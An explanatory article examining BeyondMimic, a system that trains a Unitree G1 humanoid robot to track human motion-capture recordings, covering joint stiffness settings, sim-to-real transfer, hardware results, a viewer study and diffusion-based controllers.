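The policies for the three long recordings succeeded within 10,000 iterations with adaptive sampling, but still failed after 30,000 without it. Adaptive sampling helped less with the short clips, as one would expect, because uniform sampling already returns to every second of a short clip often.

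The difference on the long recordings is large enough to be convincing, although the preprint does not report repeated runs. The test does not separate the effect of the kernel from that of practising the hard seconds more. Liao and colleagues conclude that adaptive sampling also improves robustness, but the experiment measures only whether the robot reaches the end of a recording, not how well the finished policies withstand a push.

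### The meaning of "a single setup"

In the abstract of the November 2025 revision, Liao and colleagues write that the robot learned its agile movements "with a single setup and shared hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the tolerances and the penalty weights. Training uses the same reward formula, failure rules and hyperparameters for a cartwheel as for a slow walk. The policies can still be different networks, and a policy trained only on a dance has not learned tennis movements.

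HybridRobotics' released training command takes the name of one motion, and according to the instructions, users can train any motion in LAFAN1 "without tuning any parameters". Adding a movement therefore requires another training run, but no engineer has to adjust the reward, and the new run cannot degrade the existing policies. Araújo and colleagues' retargeting experiment, in which the worst failures came from faulty references, supports the instructions' claim.

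The setup leaves a few choices open. The anchor can be the pelvis or the torso, and the reward for staying on the recorded path is optional. For some movements with a lot of ground contact, such as getting up from the floor, Liao and colleagues removed the inputs that depend on the robot's estimate of its own position and velocity. A policy without those inputs must be trained separately with a slightly different setup, so the policies that ran on the robot did not all share a single setup. These changes are still small compared with redesigning a reward for every movement.

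The number of policies in the August version is slightly unclear. According to the preprint's text, the team randomly selected 25 of the 40 LAFAN1 references, with at least one from each category, and the robot completed all of them in the second simulator. But the accompanying table lists 29 LAFAN1 entries, including one name that appears twice, and four short clips: the Ronaldo celebration, a side kick and two balances. At one policy per recording, this makes between 29 and 33 policies.

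The team also trained trackers on walking motions from LAFAN1 and AMASS, another large motion-capture collection, to produce data for the first diffusion model. The preprint does not give their number.

Frontier reports that the team trained "policies", in the plural, on about 2.5 hours of motion for the November version. 网易 reports that hundreds of movements in the journal version shared the same reward, inputs, outputs and hyperparameters, and that the team trained some references of more than three minutes together with many other skills. This could mean that one policy learned several recordings, or only that each long recording contained several skills. Neither account gives the number of policies. If the team still trained one per recording, and most of the recordings came from LAFAN1, there would have been about forty.

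## Moving the policies from simulation to the real robot

A policy that completes a three-minute dance in the simulator may make a real G1 fall within seconds. Real joints respond differently to the policy's commands, and real sensors give it less accurate inputs. Liao and colleagues tried to keep these differences small by carefully choosing how commands are converted into torque. They then varied a few physical properties during training so that the policy would tolerate the remaining errors.

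### Where the simulation goes wrong

A simple simulated motor delivers exactly the torque the controller requests. In *NeuralActuator*, Dou, Onyemelukwe and colleagues list four things that make a real motor's torque deviate from the proportional relation to current that engineers often assume: friction, heat, backlash (play between the gear teeth) and hysteresis (a response that depends on the preceding movement). They find the problem worst on low-cost robots. Real motors also lose torque at high speed, so a jump that works in simulation may fall short on hardware.

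Delay is another difference, because a simulation can pause while the network computes but a real robot keeps moving. A robot spinning at one turn per second rotates about 7 degrees in 20 milliseconds, so a command based on a reading that old is meant for a posture the robot is no longer in.

The simulator also supplies the body's exact tilt and velocity, which a real robot has to estimate. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar training method from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, which they used to run a cartwheel on both the G1 and the much larger Atlas. The average error in body tilt was 19 degrees on the G1 and less than 4 degrees on Atlas. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the inertial sensors, although the two robots followed different versions of the cartwheel.

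Contact with the ground is especially hard to simulate. A walking robot touches the floor with two feet of known shape, whereas a crawling robot may also use its knees, forearms and hands. Each contact depends on friction, how much the material gives and the exact shape of the part. Sleiman and colleagues note that small errors in these properties build up during long contact.

### Joint stiffness and damping

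The policy's output for each joint is a position setting, or setpoint. The motor control treats the joint as if a spring connected it to the setpoint and a damper slowed it down:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here *τ* is the torque, *q* the joint's angle and *q̇* its speed. The stiffness *k*<sub>p</sub> sets how hard the spring pulls, and the damping *k*<sub>d</sub> sets how strongly the joint resists motion. Liao and colleagues calculate both from the motor:

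$$k_p = I\omega^2, \qquad k_d = 2I\zeta\omega$$

The reflected inertia *I* measures how hard it is to accelerate the motor's rotor from the joint's side of the gears. It grows with the square of the gear ratio, so if the rotor turns ten times for each turn of the joint, its reflected inertia is 100 times its own inertia. The natural frequency *ω* is the rate at which the joint would swing back and forth around its setpoint without damping, and the damping ratio *ζ* determines how quickly the swings die out. Liao and colleagues set the natural frequency to 10 Hz, or 62.8 radians per second, and the damping ratio to 2.

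For a joint with a reflected inertia of 0.01 kg·m², the calculation is:

$$k_p = 0.01 \times 62.8^2 \approx 39.5\ \text{N·m/rad}, \qquad k_d = 2 \times 0.01 \times 2 \times 62.8 \approx 2.5\ \text{N·m·s/rad}$$

These values are close to those of a real joint. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) applies the same rule to the G1 and reports a stiffness of 40.18 and a damping of 2.56 for the hip joint that swings the leg forward.

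A damping ratio of 1 brings a joint to its setpoint as fast as possible without overshooting. Liao and colleagues took their rule from a June 2025 workshop talk by Marc Raibert and Farbod Farshidian, which used a ratio of 1. They doubled it to 2 because *I* includes only the motor's inertia, not that of the attached limb. If the limb raises the total inertia to four times the motor's, the effective damping ratio falls from 2 to 1 and the natural frequency from 10 Hz to 5 Hz. A straight leg swinging from the hip adds far more inertia than that, so the policy has to help stop it by moving the setpoint.

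Character animators often use much stiffer joints, which follow the commanded angles almost exactly. Liao and colleagues argue against this on a real robot because stiff joints amplify sensor noise, absorb impacts poorly and hide information about torque. The table compares the joint above with one ten times as stiff.

| Situation | Stiffness 39.5 N·m/rad | Stiffness 395 N·m/rad |
|---|---|---|
| The angle sensor is wrong by 0.01 rad | 0.4 N·m of unwanted torque | 4 N·m |
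| A landing bends the joint by an extra 5 degrees | 3.4 N·m of added resistance | 34 N·m |
| The joint holds a steady load of 20 N·m | Setpoint is 29 degrees from the actual angle | 2.9 degrees |

The last row shows why torque is easier to estimate when a joint is soft. The policy receives the joint's current angle and its own previous command, and the gap between them indicates how much torque the motor is applying. This gap is large and easy to read in a soft joint, but in a stiff joint a one-degree error in the angle would throw off the torque estimate by a third.

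### Scaling the commands to each motor's strength

The network's raw output for a joint, the action *a*, is a plain number, typically of the order of one. The software multiplies it by a scale *α* and adds the result to a fixed nominal angle *q̄*:

$$q_{\text{target}} = \bar q + \alpha a, \qquad \alpha = 0.25\,\frac{\tau_{\max}}{k_p}$$

When the joint is at rest in its nominal pose, *q* equals *q̄* and the damping term is zero. The torque is then

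$$\tau = k_p\,\alpha a = 0.25\,\tau_{\max}\,a$$

so an action of 1 asks for a quarter of the motor's maximum torque. Suppose the joint in the example has a maximum of 88 N·m, the value that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's hip settings imply. Its scale is 0.56 radians, and an action of 1 moves the setpoint 32 degrees away and produces 22 N·m.

The fraction changes as soon as the joint moves. When the joint is halfway to the setpoint, the spring pulls with only 11 N·m. If the joint is moving toward the setpoint at 4 radians per second, damping subtracts another 10 N·m.

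The scale matters most early in training, when the policy tries actions almost at random. With the scale, these actions use roughly the same share of each joint's maximum torque. The weakest wrist joints, for example, can produce about 5 N·m and have a scale of 0.075 radians. If their scale were 0.5 radians at the same stiffness, an action of 1 would require 8.4 N·m, which is more than the motor can produce.

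Liao and colleagues call the rule a heuristic. It assumes that contact usually happens near the nominal pose and that the robot's designers chose stronger motors for joints that carry heavier loads.

With joints this soft, the setpoint mainly serves to control torque. To hold 60 N·m, the joint in the example needs a setpoint 87 degrees beyond its actual angle, and the limb may be unable to reach that position. Liao and colleagues therefore do not restrict setpoints to the joint's range of motion. The penalty in the reward applies to the joint's actual angle.

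### Varying a few properties in training

Three properties of the simulated robot and floor vary at random during training.

- **Ground friction.** The policy has to cope with floors that are more or less slippery.
- **Nominal joint angles.** If a joint's zero mark is 2 degrees off, the robot misreads every angle of that joint by 2 degrees and also misplaces every setpoint by 2 degrees. Shifting the nominal angle in both the inputs and the commands reproduces this calibration error.
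- **The torso's centre of mass.** The simulated weight may sit slightly further forward, back or to one side than on the real robot.

The simulator also pushes the robot so that the policy learns to recover balance. For the G1, for example, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman vary the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2 and move the torso's centre of mass by up to 2.5 cm forward or back and up to 5 cm sideways or vertically. Every one to three seconds, a push changes the robot's forward and sideways speeds by up to 0.5 m/s each.

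Wider variation in the simulated conditions makes a policy more cautious. On a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a robot whose feet carry just its weight can accelerate sideways at about 3 m/s² before it slips. At 1.2 the limit is four times as high. A policy that cannot tell the two floors apart must use movements that work on both, which rules out the sharpest turns. If limb masses, motor strength and delays also vary widely, the policy has to allow for bad values of all of them at once. BeyondMimic's policy has little ability to tell conditions apart, because its only record of earlier slips is its previous command. Narrow variation therefore suits it better than it would suit a policy with a memory.

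Narrow variation also leaves the policy unprepared for some conditions. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman hung weights on the hand of a G1 whose policy had been trained without a load. At 4 kg, the elbow sagged by 15.5 degrees. With a policy trained with random forces on the hands, it sagged by only 6.6 degrees, though they ran each policy only once. The robot carries nothing under BeyondMimic's tracking policies, so this matters little for dancing, but it would matter for lifting a box. An unfamiliar surface caused less trouble, as Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's standard policy could squat on a soft mattress after training only on firm ground.

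ASAP, the earlier system that copied athletes' celebrations, instead corrects the simulator with measurements from the robot's internal sensors and a motion-capture system, as Lindahl describes. This can capture errors that engineers didn't anticipate, including errors in the motors. The Decoder reports that ASAP reduced the difference between simulated and real movement by about 53% compared with existing methods, but that motors often overheated during data collection and two robots were damaged. BeyondMimic doesn't need this data collection, but its engineers have to model the robot accurately beforehand.

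### Running the policies on the robot

Liao and colleagues wrote the software that runs on the robot in C++, a programming language suited to fast, predictable control. The network takes under a millisecond per step, less than 5% of the 20 milliseconds between commands, so the G1's own processor can easily keep up. The larger diffusion model is slow enough that its training has to include simulated delay.

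A separate program estimates the state of the robot's body 500 times a second, or ten times for each command. No onboard sensor directly measures how fast the pelvis is moving through the room, but the program can calculate this when a foot is planted, because the leg's joint angles and speeds then show how the pelvis is moving relative to a fixed point. The program detects contact with a momentum observer, which compares the robot's actual motion with the motion that gravity and the motors should produce. Any difference indicates an outside force, such as the floor pushing on a foot. A Kalman filter then combines the leg measurements with the inertial sensor's readings, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable at that moment.

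In the tracking experiments, the robot could follow a recording without motion-capture cameras around the room, although its estimate of its position could slowly drift.

The released software, HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Inference*, keeps the joint order, stiffness and damping in the same file as the trained network. This prevents simple but dangerous setup errors. If an engineer entered a stiffness 20% too high, the motor would pull the joint toward the same setpoint 20% harder, and if the knee and hip were swapped, the knee's commands would go to the hip.

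The software can run a policy in MuJoCo, the second simulator, before anyone tries it on a robot. A policy that relies on a quirk of the training simulator may fail there, where it can't damage a robot. On the real G1, an operator puts the robot in a standby pose, then starts the policy with a button on the remote control. Another button triggers an emergency stop, which makes the joints resist motion without holding a position. In the released instructions, the user connects a computer to the robot by cable, though Liao and colleagues ran their policies on the robot itself.

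### When other body parts touch the ground

The velocity estimate depends on the hands or feet making contact as expected. When the robot gets up from the floor, it may rest on its knees, forearms or back, and a foot may slide while the estimator treats it as planted. If the foot slides at 0.3 m/s, the estimated pelvis velocity can be wrong by the same amount, and after two seconds the estimated position would be off by 60 cm. The policy might then make the robot lunge to correct a position error that does not exist.

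Liao and colleagues used two remedies for these movements. One was LiDAR-inertial odometry, which corrects the position estimate by comparing successive laser scans of the surroundings to work out how far the robot has moved. The other was to remove the position error and the linear velocity from the policy's inputs, so that the policy could not react to a false estimate. But the policy then has no measure of how far the robot has strayed from the recorded path.

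Even so, drift occasionally made the robot fall or fail, particularly when it was getting up. Liao and colleagues left it to future research to develop an estimator that works for all such movements.

Sleiman and colleagues' results suggest that many contact-heavy movements do not need a state estimator, since their policies never use one. Using one policy, a G1 climbed onto a box 75 cm high, more than half the robot's height, and using another, it climbed down. Each policy succeeded in all five consecutive attempts, without any measurement of where the box was. Every trial that started within 10 cm and 17 degrees of the nominal starting position succeeded, but some that started outside that range failed.

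### Evidence for the individual choices

Liao and colleagues write that their policies' successful transfer to the real robot "likely stems from careful problem formulation and implementation", and mention accurate modelling, limited randomization, the choice of inputs and outputs, and fast software. In the August preprint, they test none of these separately for the tracking policies. The only design choice they test on its own is adaptive sampling, and only in simulation. According to NetEase (网易), the journal article attributes the success to the combination rather than to any single part.

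Amadio and Mingo Hoffman later compared BeyondMimic's stiffness, damping and action scales with a common alternative that has mostly stiffer joints and the same action scale for every joint. They trained a policy with each setup on 11,151 motions and tested both in simulation on 1,024 others. Neither policy fell, and neither was clearly more accurate, but the stiffer one's peak torque was 13% higher on average and 41% higher in the upper body.

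On a real G1, they found a similar difference during a crouch. The peak torque was 54.5 N·m with BeyondMimic's settings and 75.2 N·m with the stiffer ones, while the average torque across all joints was almost identical. The ankles also oscillated more with the stiffer settings. These results support using soft joints, but the stiffer policy still completed the movements, so BeyondMimic's settings are not essential for transfer. The two sets of settings also differed in more than stiffness. At the hip, for example, the stiffer settings had two and a half times the stiffness but slightly less damping, which could itself cause oscillation.

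ZEST also calculates stiffness and damping from the motors' inertia, and it works on both Atlas and the G1. Farshidian, one of ZEST's project leads, co-presented the rule that Liao and colleagues adopted, so ZEST's success is weaker evidence for the rule than an independent team's would be.

BeyondMimic's choice to define joint commands around a fixed nominal pose looks less well chosen. In ZEST, the policy outputs corrections to the recorded joint angles. When Sleiman and colleagues replaced these with commands that did not start from the recorded angles, they got the worst result in their simulated comparisons. They explain that an untrained policy produces small outputs. If an episode starts in the middle of a cartwheel, small corrections keep the setpoints near the recorded pose, whereas small offsets from a fixed pose pull the limbs away from the recorded one. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman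 found that correcting the recorded angles helped much less, reducing errors in body and joint positions by about 5% and making no consistent difference to errors at the pelvis. BeyondMimic's policies still learned their movements, perhaps because soft joints pull less violently toward a distant setpoint.

The evidence for leaving out earlier observations, as BeyondMimic does, is mixed. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found that removing a history of ten steps increased errors in the position and orientation of the pelvis by 38–50%. But in ZEST, Sleiman and colleagues found that adding history slowed training or stopped it from succeeding, and that longer histories were worse. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's network has a separate part for compressing the history, which ZEST's simple network lacks. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's policy also has no direct input for the body's linear velocity, so it may need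 the history to infer that velocity. BeyondMimic usually gets the velocity from its state estimator, so it may benefit less from a history.

Liao and colleagues' decisions to randomize just three properties and to use fast C++ software still rest on their judgement. Researchers could test both decisions directly by running the same movements on the same robot with wider randomization, or with a few milliseconds of added delay, and counting the falls.

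## How well the robot reproduces human motion

Liao and colleagues first tested their tracking policies in MuJoCo, the second simulator, where a simulated G1 performed whole recordings. The real robot then performed mostly excerpts. The simulated runs cover far more movement, but they don't test the policies with real motors, sensors and floors.

### Whole recordings in simulation, excerpts on the robot

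The simulated robot completed all 25 LAFAN1 recordings that the team picked at random for the August 2025 preprint. Liao and colleagues say they chose the real robot's clips deliberately, because their test area was small and they wanted challenging passages with fast movement or a lot of ground contact. The size of the area matters because a tracking policy follows the recorded path and cannot turn back at a wall.

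The preprint gives start and end times for most of the clips, so it is possible to work out what the robot performed.

| Theme | Recordings listed as completed in simulation | Clips on the robot | Length of those clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6 | 8 | 184 s |
| Dancing | 8 | 5 | 258 s, plus one whole dance and the end of another |
| Running | 4 | 3 | 98 s |
| Falling and getting up | 3 | 4 | 73 s |
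| Jumping | 3 | 3 | 49 s |
| Fighting and sports | 2 | 2 | 9 s, plus the end of one recording |
| Fighting | 3 | 0 | – |

The simulation column follows the preprint's list of 29 entries, which is longer than the preprint's text implies. The robot column totals 25 clips. Adding the four short clips from earlier systems gives the 29 hardware clips that Liao and colleagues report.

The LAFAN1 clips come from 14 recordings and total roughly 15 minutes, most of it walking and dancing. The clips with printed start and end times add up to just over 11 minutes. The rest are one whole dance of about three minutes and two passages that run to the end of their recordings.

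Reports on the later versions of the paper differ on how many motion clips were run on the physical robot. The November preprint by Liao and colleagues gives 30, while 网易's account of the journal article gives 21, about 15 minutes in total. 商傳媒 later reported 30, but this doesn't resolve the difference because its report relies on the technology site Hackster.io, which may have used the preprint's number.

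None of these accounts explains the difference. The August clips also lasted about 15 minutes in total, so the team may have divided similar material into fewer pieces, although the later versions also include new movements. If 15 minutes is right, about a tenth of the 2.5 hours of motion that the team checked in simulation has also run on hardware.

The team chose difficult clips for the hardware test, which made it harder than a random sample would have. However, the August preprint does not report how many clips the team tried and left out, so the selection may also favor clips the robot performed well.

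### The movements

Developers of earlier systems, who had concentrated on a few movements, had shown the Ronaldo celebration and the side kick once at a time. Liao and colleagues had their robot repeat short clips like these five times in a row, with an operator restarting the policy by hand, and saw no loss of stability or accuracy. 网易 reports the same result for the journal version, with five consecutive jump-turns from the celebration.

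Repetition is a useful test because Frontier lists stumbling at the start and end of a motion among the weaknesses the team acknowledges. The robot had to land steadily enough each time to begin the next run-up.

The robot also stood on one leg and performed the swallow balance, tipping its body forward over one leg while stretching the other out behind. It sometimes had to recover its balance, but it completed the motions. Unlike HuB's developers, Liao and colleagues needed no separate tuning for these poses.

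The most athletic movements in the August version come from the long recordings. The robot hopped on one leg and on both, sprinted out and back, turned two cartwheels in a row, and jumped forward while spinning by 180 or 360 degrees. A policy that learns such a jump from a three-minute recording cannot specialize in it, because it also has to learn the steps before and after. Later systems have gone further. Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) reports that one of them, OmniXtreme, can do backflips and the gymnast's leg circles known as Thomas flares.

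Other clips test style more than strength. The robot danced the Charleston, moonwalked, walked like an elderly person, dropped from a walk into a crawl, and copied badminton and tennis strokes. These clips test imitation better than some of the stunts do, because a robot could stay upright through a tennis stroke without looking like a tennis player. Liao and colleagues write that casual observers recognize the movements instantly, but as of August they had not yet tested this with observers.

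In the August tests, the robot performed none of the three recordings that consist only of fighting. The team partly filled this gap in November by adding an aerial cartwheel, a spin kick and a flip kick.

### The aerial cartwheel

An aerial cartwheel is a cartwheel in which the hands don't touch the ground. The robot has to get all its height and rotation from its legs before takeoff, because it has nothing to push against in the air. It can still turn faster by pulling its limbs in or slower by stretching them out.

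网易, citing the journal article, reports a peak acceleration of 31 m/s², a little over three times the acceleration of gravity. The pelvis rotated at up to 15.7 radians per second, or two and a half turns per second, and averaged 7.01 radians per second. That average is about 90% of the team's figure for skilled people performing aerial movements, which is about 7.75 radians per second. The robot landed under control and needed almost no extra movement to recover.

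The comparison is loose because the robot and the human differ in size. IEEE RAS gives 1.3 m as the G1's height and 1.8 m as a plausible height for a human demonstrator. Time in the air grows with the square root of jump height, so if both jumped to the same fraction of their own height, the person would stay in the air about 18% longer, and the robot would have to rotate about 18% faster to complete the same turn. Increased by that amount, the human's rotation speed would be about 9.1 radians per second, and the robot reached 77% of that.

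The robot completed the turn, so it probably jumped higher for its size or did more of the turn while a foot was still on the ground. Its rotation is close to a skilled person's in absolute terms, which is impressive for a machine that has electric motors and weighs about 35 kg. But the human figure comes from earlier measurements of other people, so it doesn't show how closely the robot followed its own reference motion.

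### Outdoor trials

The team also took the robot outside, onto soft soil, fallen leaves and uneven ground. According to 网易, the training data included none of these. The robot still completed aerial cartwheels, consecutive cartwheels, crawling, a jump up from the ground and several movements inspired by martial arts.

Jumping is hard on soft soil because the ground gives way under the foot. The same push produces a slower take-off, so the robot lands earlier than in the recording. A robot that only replayed its commands would land badly. The trials therefore suggest that the policies correct for errors well beyond the changes in friction, joint calibration and weight distribution introduced in training.

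Frontier reports that the team used the manufacturer's figures for the robot and skipped system identification, the process of measuring a particular robot and adjusting the simulator to match. This makes the outdoor results more surprising, though 网易 does not report how many attempts those results took.

### How often the robot succeeds

A video of a cartwheel proves that the robot can do one, but not that it usually succeeds. *Agibot Lingxi X2*, a heise online report on another humanoid's somersault, cautions that robot acrobatics sometimes fail and that videos often show only the successes.

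The five repetitions are the closest the August preprint comes to a hardware success rate, but they are weak evidence of high reliability. A policy with an 80% success rate would complete five attempts in a row about a third of the time, and one with a 55% success rate would do so about 5% of the time. Five successes therefore make a very unreliable policy unlikely, but they barely help distinguish an 85% success rate from a 99% one.

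Some other teams do report their failures. *MimicAgent* (2026), which describes a method for four-legged robots, reports five hardware trials for each of five skills. The robot succeeded every time at trotting, walking on its front legs and a spinning transition, and four times out of five at each of two skating and rolling skills. Five trials per skill is few, but readers can see that 2 of the 25 attempts failed. A similar count for the G1's cartwheels would have taken the BeyondMimic team an afternoon and perhaps required some repairs.

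Results are better in simulation. In Araújo and colleagues' retargeting experiment, BeyondMimic policies trained on Unitree's data almost never failed once the researchers chose suitable starting frames, but those runs did not involve real motors or soft ground.

### How closely it follows the recording

The August preprint contains no measurements of the real robot's tracking error, so its claims of high motion quality rest on the videos. Sleiman and colleagues measured these errors for their own method, ZEST, and found that the Atlas robot followed recordings of walking and jogging more closely than those of rolls, crawls, cartwheels and breakdancing. If the same is true of BeyondMimic, the robot is probably less accurate in the most spectacular clips than in the others.

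A large error can be hard to see in a video. Sleiman and colleagues describe the G1's cartwheel as comparable in quality to Atlas's, although the G1's tilt error averages 19 degrees. Viewers do not see the reference motion beside the robot, and the movement is still recognizable as a cartwheel with that much error.

A robot can complete a recording in simulation without reproducing the motion accurately. *MimicAgent* analyzes four skills that its robot failed to learn, all of them jumps or turns on the spot. A robot that stayed where it was and only copied the joint movements would have earned 96.5–99.3% of the full reward for those skills.

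BeyondMimic's failure rules detect when a robot skips a high jump, but not when it faces the wrong way. A simulated robot could in principle jump without spinning and still reach the end of the recording, though it would score lower for rotation speed. The hardware videos rule this out for the movements they show, since a missing 360-degree spin would be obvious.

### The viewer study

For the November preprint, the team asked 77 people to compare how the robot walked and ran under BeyondMimic's tracking policies and under Unitree's built-in controller. Frontier reports that the viewers judged BeyondMimic's version more human-like and natural 70.8% of the time. 商傳媒 gives the same percentage but describes the judgement only as "more human-like". Neither reports the exact question, the length of the clips or separate results for walking and running.

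Each of the 77 viewers probably made more than one choice, because with one choice each, the nearest possible results would have been 70.1% and 71.4%. Two choices each could give 109 out of 154, or 70.8%. Answers from the same person are not independent, but even with only 77 independent choices, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

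The strength of the preference depends on whether viewers could rate a pair as equal. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) includes a similar study that did allow this. Its 46 participants each watched ten pairs of roughly ten-second clips of simulated humanoids and could choose the left clip, the right clip or "equally natural". A large majority preferred the researchers' method, Puppeteer, to another learning method, TD-MPC2.

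Without a "no difference" option, a viewer who sees no difference has to guess. A score of 70.8% could mean that BeyondMimic looked clearly better in about 42% of the comparisons and viewers guessed in the rest. It could also mean that many viewers had strong preferences, some for BeyondMimic and some against it.

The choice of baseline limits what the comparison can show more than the sample size does. Unitree's controller has to keep the robot upright while a user steers it, as do the conventional methods that NetEase criticizes for bent knees and constant stepping. BeyondMimic's tracking policy replays a human performance and cannot respond to a joystick, so it would be surprising if its motion did not look more human.

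A comparison with GMT, TWIST or another system that imitates recordings would have been a much better test of the November abstract's claim of "state-of-the-art human-like performance". The viewers judged only walking and running, so there is no comparable evidence for the dances, kicks and tennis strokes.

Including clips of real people in the same test would also let researchers measure how far the G1's walk still is from a person's, as well as how much it improves on the walk that Unitree supplies. *Towards Motion Turing Test* (2026) introduces a dataset for judging how human a robot's movement looks, with clips of many physical humanoids, simulations and people.

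## Combining many skills in one diffusion model

A tracking policy needs a reference motion for every moment, so it can walk to a door only if someone supplies a recording of that exact walk. If a user pushes a joystick to the left, the recordings probably don't include a left turn that starts from the robot's current stride. An engineer could record one, but the user may push the joystick in another direction half a second later.

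An engineer also could not chain the August 2025 policies together. Switching from a walking policy to a running policy in mid-stride would be safe only if the robot's pose were close to one in the running recording. To pursue a goal, the robot must continually generate new movements and the joint commands to carry them out.

### Three ways to generate movement

The state, *s*, is where the parts of the body are and how fast they are moving at a given moment. The action, *a*, is the set of joint commands at that moment. *Diffuse-CLoC* (Huang, Truong and colleagues, 2025) sorts diffusion-based controllers by which of these the diffusion model generates.

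Many systems use a planner and a tracker. The planner is a diffusion model that generates future states, *p*(*s*), and the tracker is a separate policy that turns them into actions, *p*(*a*|*s*). The tracker follows this plan instead of a recording. In *CLoSD* (2024), for example, a user types a text prompt, and a simulated character walks to an object, strikes it with a chosen hand or foot, or sits down. Planners are easy to steer because most goals, such as reaching a door, describe states.

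The weakness of this design is that the planner can produce movements unlike the cleaner ones the tracker was trained on. A planner trained only on motion capture has no model of forces, so the feet in its plans may slide or sink into the floor, and the body may float. Steering makes the plans worse, since pushing a walk away from a pillar can produce a sidestep that no performer took. The tracker then falls behind the plan, and the planner has to continue from a state unlike those in its training data.

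*UniPhys*, which presents another diffusion controller, says this "domain gap" makes motion worse and means such systems must be fine-tuned for each task. NetEase adds that the tracker's ability limits the quality of the result, however good the plan is. To address this, *CLoSD* trains its tracker further on the planner's output. According to Huang and colleagues, RobotMDM instead adjusts the planner, using the tracker's estimate of the reward a movement will earn.

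An action-only model avoids the mismatch by generating joint commands directly from recent observations. Its commands tend to be physically realistic because it learned them from a controller that worked in simulation. But the RAI Institute, which helped to develop Diffuse-CLoC, says that steering methods that work well on body positions are hard to apply to actions. If the goal is a spot 2 m to the left, for example, the settings for 29 joints do not show where the robot will end up, and working that out would require simulating every contact with the floor. Engineers can train the model with the goal as an extra input, but each new kind of goal then requires more training.

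BeyondMimic uses a state-action model, which generates states and actions together, *p*(*s*, *a*). A cost function can score the predicted positions, as in a planner. Because the model has learned which commands accompany which movements, changing the predicted movement also changes the commands.

### From Diffuser to Diffuse-CLoC

Generating states and actions together dates back at least to Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues published in 2022. Engineers could steer it with a reward, but Huang and colleagues describe its robustness as limited. Decision Diffuser, published in 2023, uses only the generated states and passes them to an inverse dynamics model, a separate network that predicts which action leads from one state to the next. This was more robust, but it separated planning from control again.

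PDP, from 2024, is an action-only model for simulated characters. Its developers included Takara Truong and C. Karen Liu, who later worked on BeyondMimic. Later state-action models use PDP's method of collecting data, which is to disturb the character and record how an expert policy recovers.

Diffuse-CLoC combines this data collection with Diffuser's joint generation, and it changes how information flows through the network. It uses a Transformer, a network that processes a sequence of items and learns how much each item should draw on the others, a mechanism called attention. Diffuser had merged each state with its action into one item and let it draw only on its neighbours. Diffuse-CLoC keeps states and actions separate and gives them different rules:

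- A state can draw on every other state, past or future, but on no actions.
- An action can draw only on the states up to its own time step and on earlier actions.

These rules let a distant goal affect the next command indirectly. If the predicted path hits a pillar in one second, the network uses that prediction to compute its internal representation of the robot's known current state, then uses that representation to compute the next action. Actions cannot use the future states directly because predictions far ahead contain the most noise and errors.

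Huang and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks for a simulated character. In the forest task, it had to cross an 8 by 9 m area with 15 randomly placed pillars. In the jump task, it had to clear a box 30 to 50 cm tall.

| What an action can draw on | Forest success | Jump success |
|---|---|---|
| Current and past states, past actions | 96% | 71% |
| All states and actions | 58% | 53% |
| Only neighbouring time steps, as in Diffuser | 0% | 0% |

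The prediction horizon mattered just as much. With a horizon of about half a second, the character circled among the pillars and never reached its goal. The success rate rose to 96% with a one-second horizon but fell to 19% with two seconds, because the model committed to poor routes too early. The best horizon may be different for other tasks.

If the model started a new prediction from scratch at every step, the character might start to pass a pillar on the left and switch to the right a moment later. Diffuse-CLoC therefore keeps its partly denoised predictions from one step to the next. At each step, it executes the next action, adds pure noise at the end of the sequence and removes some noise from everything in between. When Huang and colleagues stopped reusing the predicted states, success in the jump task fell from 71% to 43%, because the character loses momentum if it changes plan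 during the run-up. Success in the forest stayed at 96%.

### A single model against a planner and a tracker

To compare Diffuse-CLoC with the older design, Huang and colleagues built a diffusion planner and paired it with PHC+, an existing tracker. They tried five intervals between new plans, ranging from 1 to 32 steps. The table shows the planner and tracker's best result for each task across the five intervals.

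| Task in simulation | Planner and tracker | Diffuse-CLoC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking while being pushed: falls | 26% | 16% |
| Forest: success | 83% | 96% |
| Jump: success | 22% | 71% |
| Filling in between given poses: falls | 38% | 31% |

PHC+ also produced the movements that Diffuse-CLoC learned from, so a better teacher cannot explain the large difference in jumping. Huang and colleagues attribute it to steering, which pushed the plans beyond what the tracker could do. However, *CLoSD* had fine-tuned its tracker on the planner's output and they did not, so they compared their model with a fairly weak form of the older design.

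Omar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *DiPLO*. Their simulated G1 had to pick up a box, carry it and put it down. An attempt counted as survival if the robot neither fell nor dropped the box, and as a task success if the box also ended up within 15 cm and 30 degrees of its goal.

| Design | Survival | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and tracker | 96.5% | 51.9% |
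| Action-only, similar to PDP | 87.5% | 45.3% |
| State-action, similar to BeyondMimic | 58.2% | 8.2% |

Omar and colleagues prefer a separate tracker, partly because reinforcement learning lets it practise recovering from its own mistakes. A diffusion model that generates actions learns from a fixed set of examples instead. Omar and colleagues collected about 85 hours of examples, but no set of examples covers every way a robot can stumble.

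Diffusion training also rewards a model for covering all the movements in its data. If the data contain two good ways to recover, an imperfect model may sometimes generate a movement in between. If the model outputs a plan, the tracker may be able to correct this error, but a joint command goes straight to the motors, so the same error can upset the robot's balance.

Their third reason is speed. On their hardware, the diffusion model could make at most 12.5 predictions per second, while the tracker issued 50 commands per second. This difference matters on a real robot, but it cannot explain the figures in the table, because in that test both action-generating models made a new prediction at every control step.

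The state-action model's low score has other possible causes. The two better designs received the goal and a reference motion as inputs in both training and testing. The state-action model received neither in training. During the test, a cost function and future poses from the reference motion steered it. The test therefore compares ways of specifying a goal as well as ways of generating movement. The state-action model also followed the first version of BeyondMimic, so it lacked the autoencoder that Liao and colleagues added later.

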